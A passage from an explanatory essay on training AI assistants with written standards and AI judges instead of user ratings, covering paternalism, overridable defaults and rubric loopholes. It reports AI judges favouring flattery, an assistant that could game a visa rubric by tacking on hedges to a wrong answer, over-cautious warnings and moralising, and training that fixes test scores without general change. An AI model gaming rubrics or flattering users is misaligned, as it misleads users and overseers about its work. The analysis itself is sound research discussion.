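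Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. Informed preferences work when people change their minds because they have learned something, but people's values also drift or adapt to their surroundings, including addictive things. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a friendlier chatbot made people want AI companionship more. Those people were not better informed than before. They might judge the chatbot one way before the four weeks and the opposite way afterward, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give each judgment.

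There seem to be no published trials of assistants trained on long-term aims that their users set. The closest evidence comes from the shopping experiment, in which people lowered their ratings of one chatbot after learning what they had bought. However, they were responding to a new fact, and nobody has shown that reflection alone would change ratings as much.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose someone who has quarrelled with her sister asks for sympathy, and the developer's rubric gives more points to a response about her own part in the quarrel. She is an adult who said what she wanted, and a company has decided that she should get something else. She also knows her sister, their history and how much criticism she can take that evening, and the rubric's author doesn't. The objection is stronger if the company appeals to what she would want on reflection, because she can't inspect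 that prediction and the company could defend almost any interference the same way. One company's idea of a good life could also reach hundreds of millions of users.

One reply is that no signal is neutral. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours what people feel when they click. Training on return visits favours habits, whether or not people are glad to have them, and pooling users' choices favours the majority. A developer who writes no standard has still decided which of users' wants count. That is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular standard, and training on a bad rubric can serve users worse than training on their clicks.

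A better reply to the objection distinguishes the user's ends from the ways an assistant may influence her. The standard "Don't advise people to cut off relatives" makes a decision for her, while "Don't say she is blameless when her own account suggests otherwise" leaves the decision to her and only rules out misleading her about it. The objection therefore applies much less to standards of honesty than to standards about how to live. It still applies to some extent, since someone may knowingly ask for an hour of flattery.

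Developers can handle many such requests by making a standard a default that users can change. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the principles that the Model Spec marks as user-level. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude may object to the way someone wants a bug fixed but should then try to fix it that way. They also count needless warnings, unrequested moralising and excessive clarifying questions as failures. Askell describes the aim in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

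Defaults still influence people who never change them, and users can only override a default they know about. Some of a developer's decisions can't be overridden at all. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the people who protested had no setting that would bring it back.

### Judges, loopholes and uneven generalisation

An AI judge has to interpret the standard, and different judges interpret it differently. For example, OpenAI says that different models can rank responses differently when they apply the Model Spec's line that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI also expects its judge's earlier training on human preferences to influence how the judge reads the Spec. Faults in users' choices can therefore still affect the judge's rankings. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges favoured flattering responses more often than people did, so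 a judge may overlook flattery that a standard prohibits.

Broad wording gives a judge more room for this. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested was trained on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, yet it did not steer the assistant away from disempowering responses. Specific wording is easier to apply but easier to exploit. Under the visa rubric, the wrong answer scores 1 out of 10. Adding "check with the immigration office" raises it to 3, and adding "I'm not certain" raises it to 5, even though the student still reads that she can work. An assistant trained on this rubric might end every answer with both phrases.

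Askell and Carlsmith worry about a subtler effect of specific rules. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when it didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs, and behave that way in other situations too. This is one reason they mostly explain principles and let Claude judge how to apply them, though they accept that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to check.

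Some evidence supports teaching models reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training cases were very different from the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test could have mistaken a narrow improvement for a general one.

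These experiments measured whether a model misbehaves, not whether its users are better off months later. Their success also seems atypical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, an assistant could learn from a rubric to be candid about visas and still flatter the same student about her business plan.
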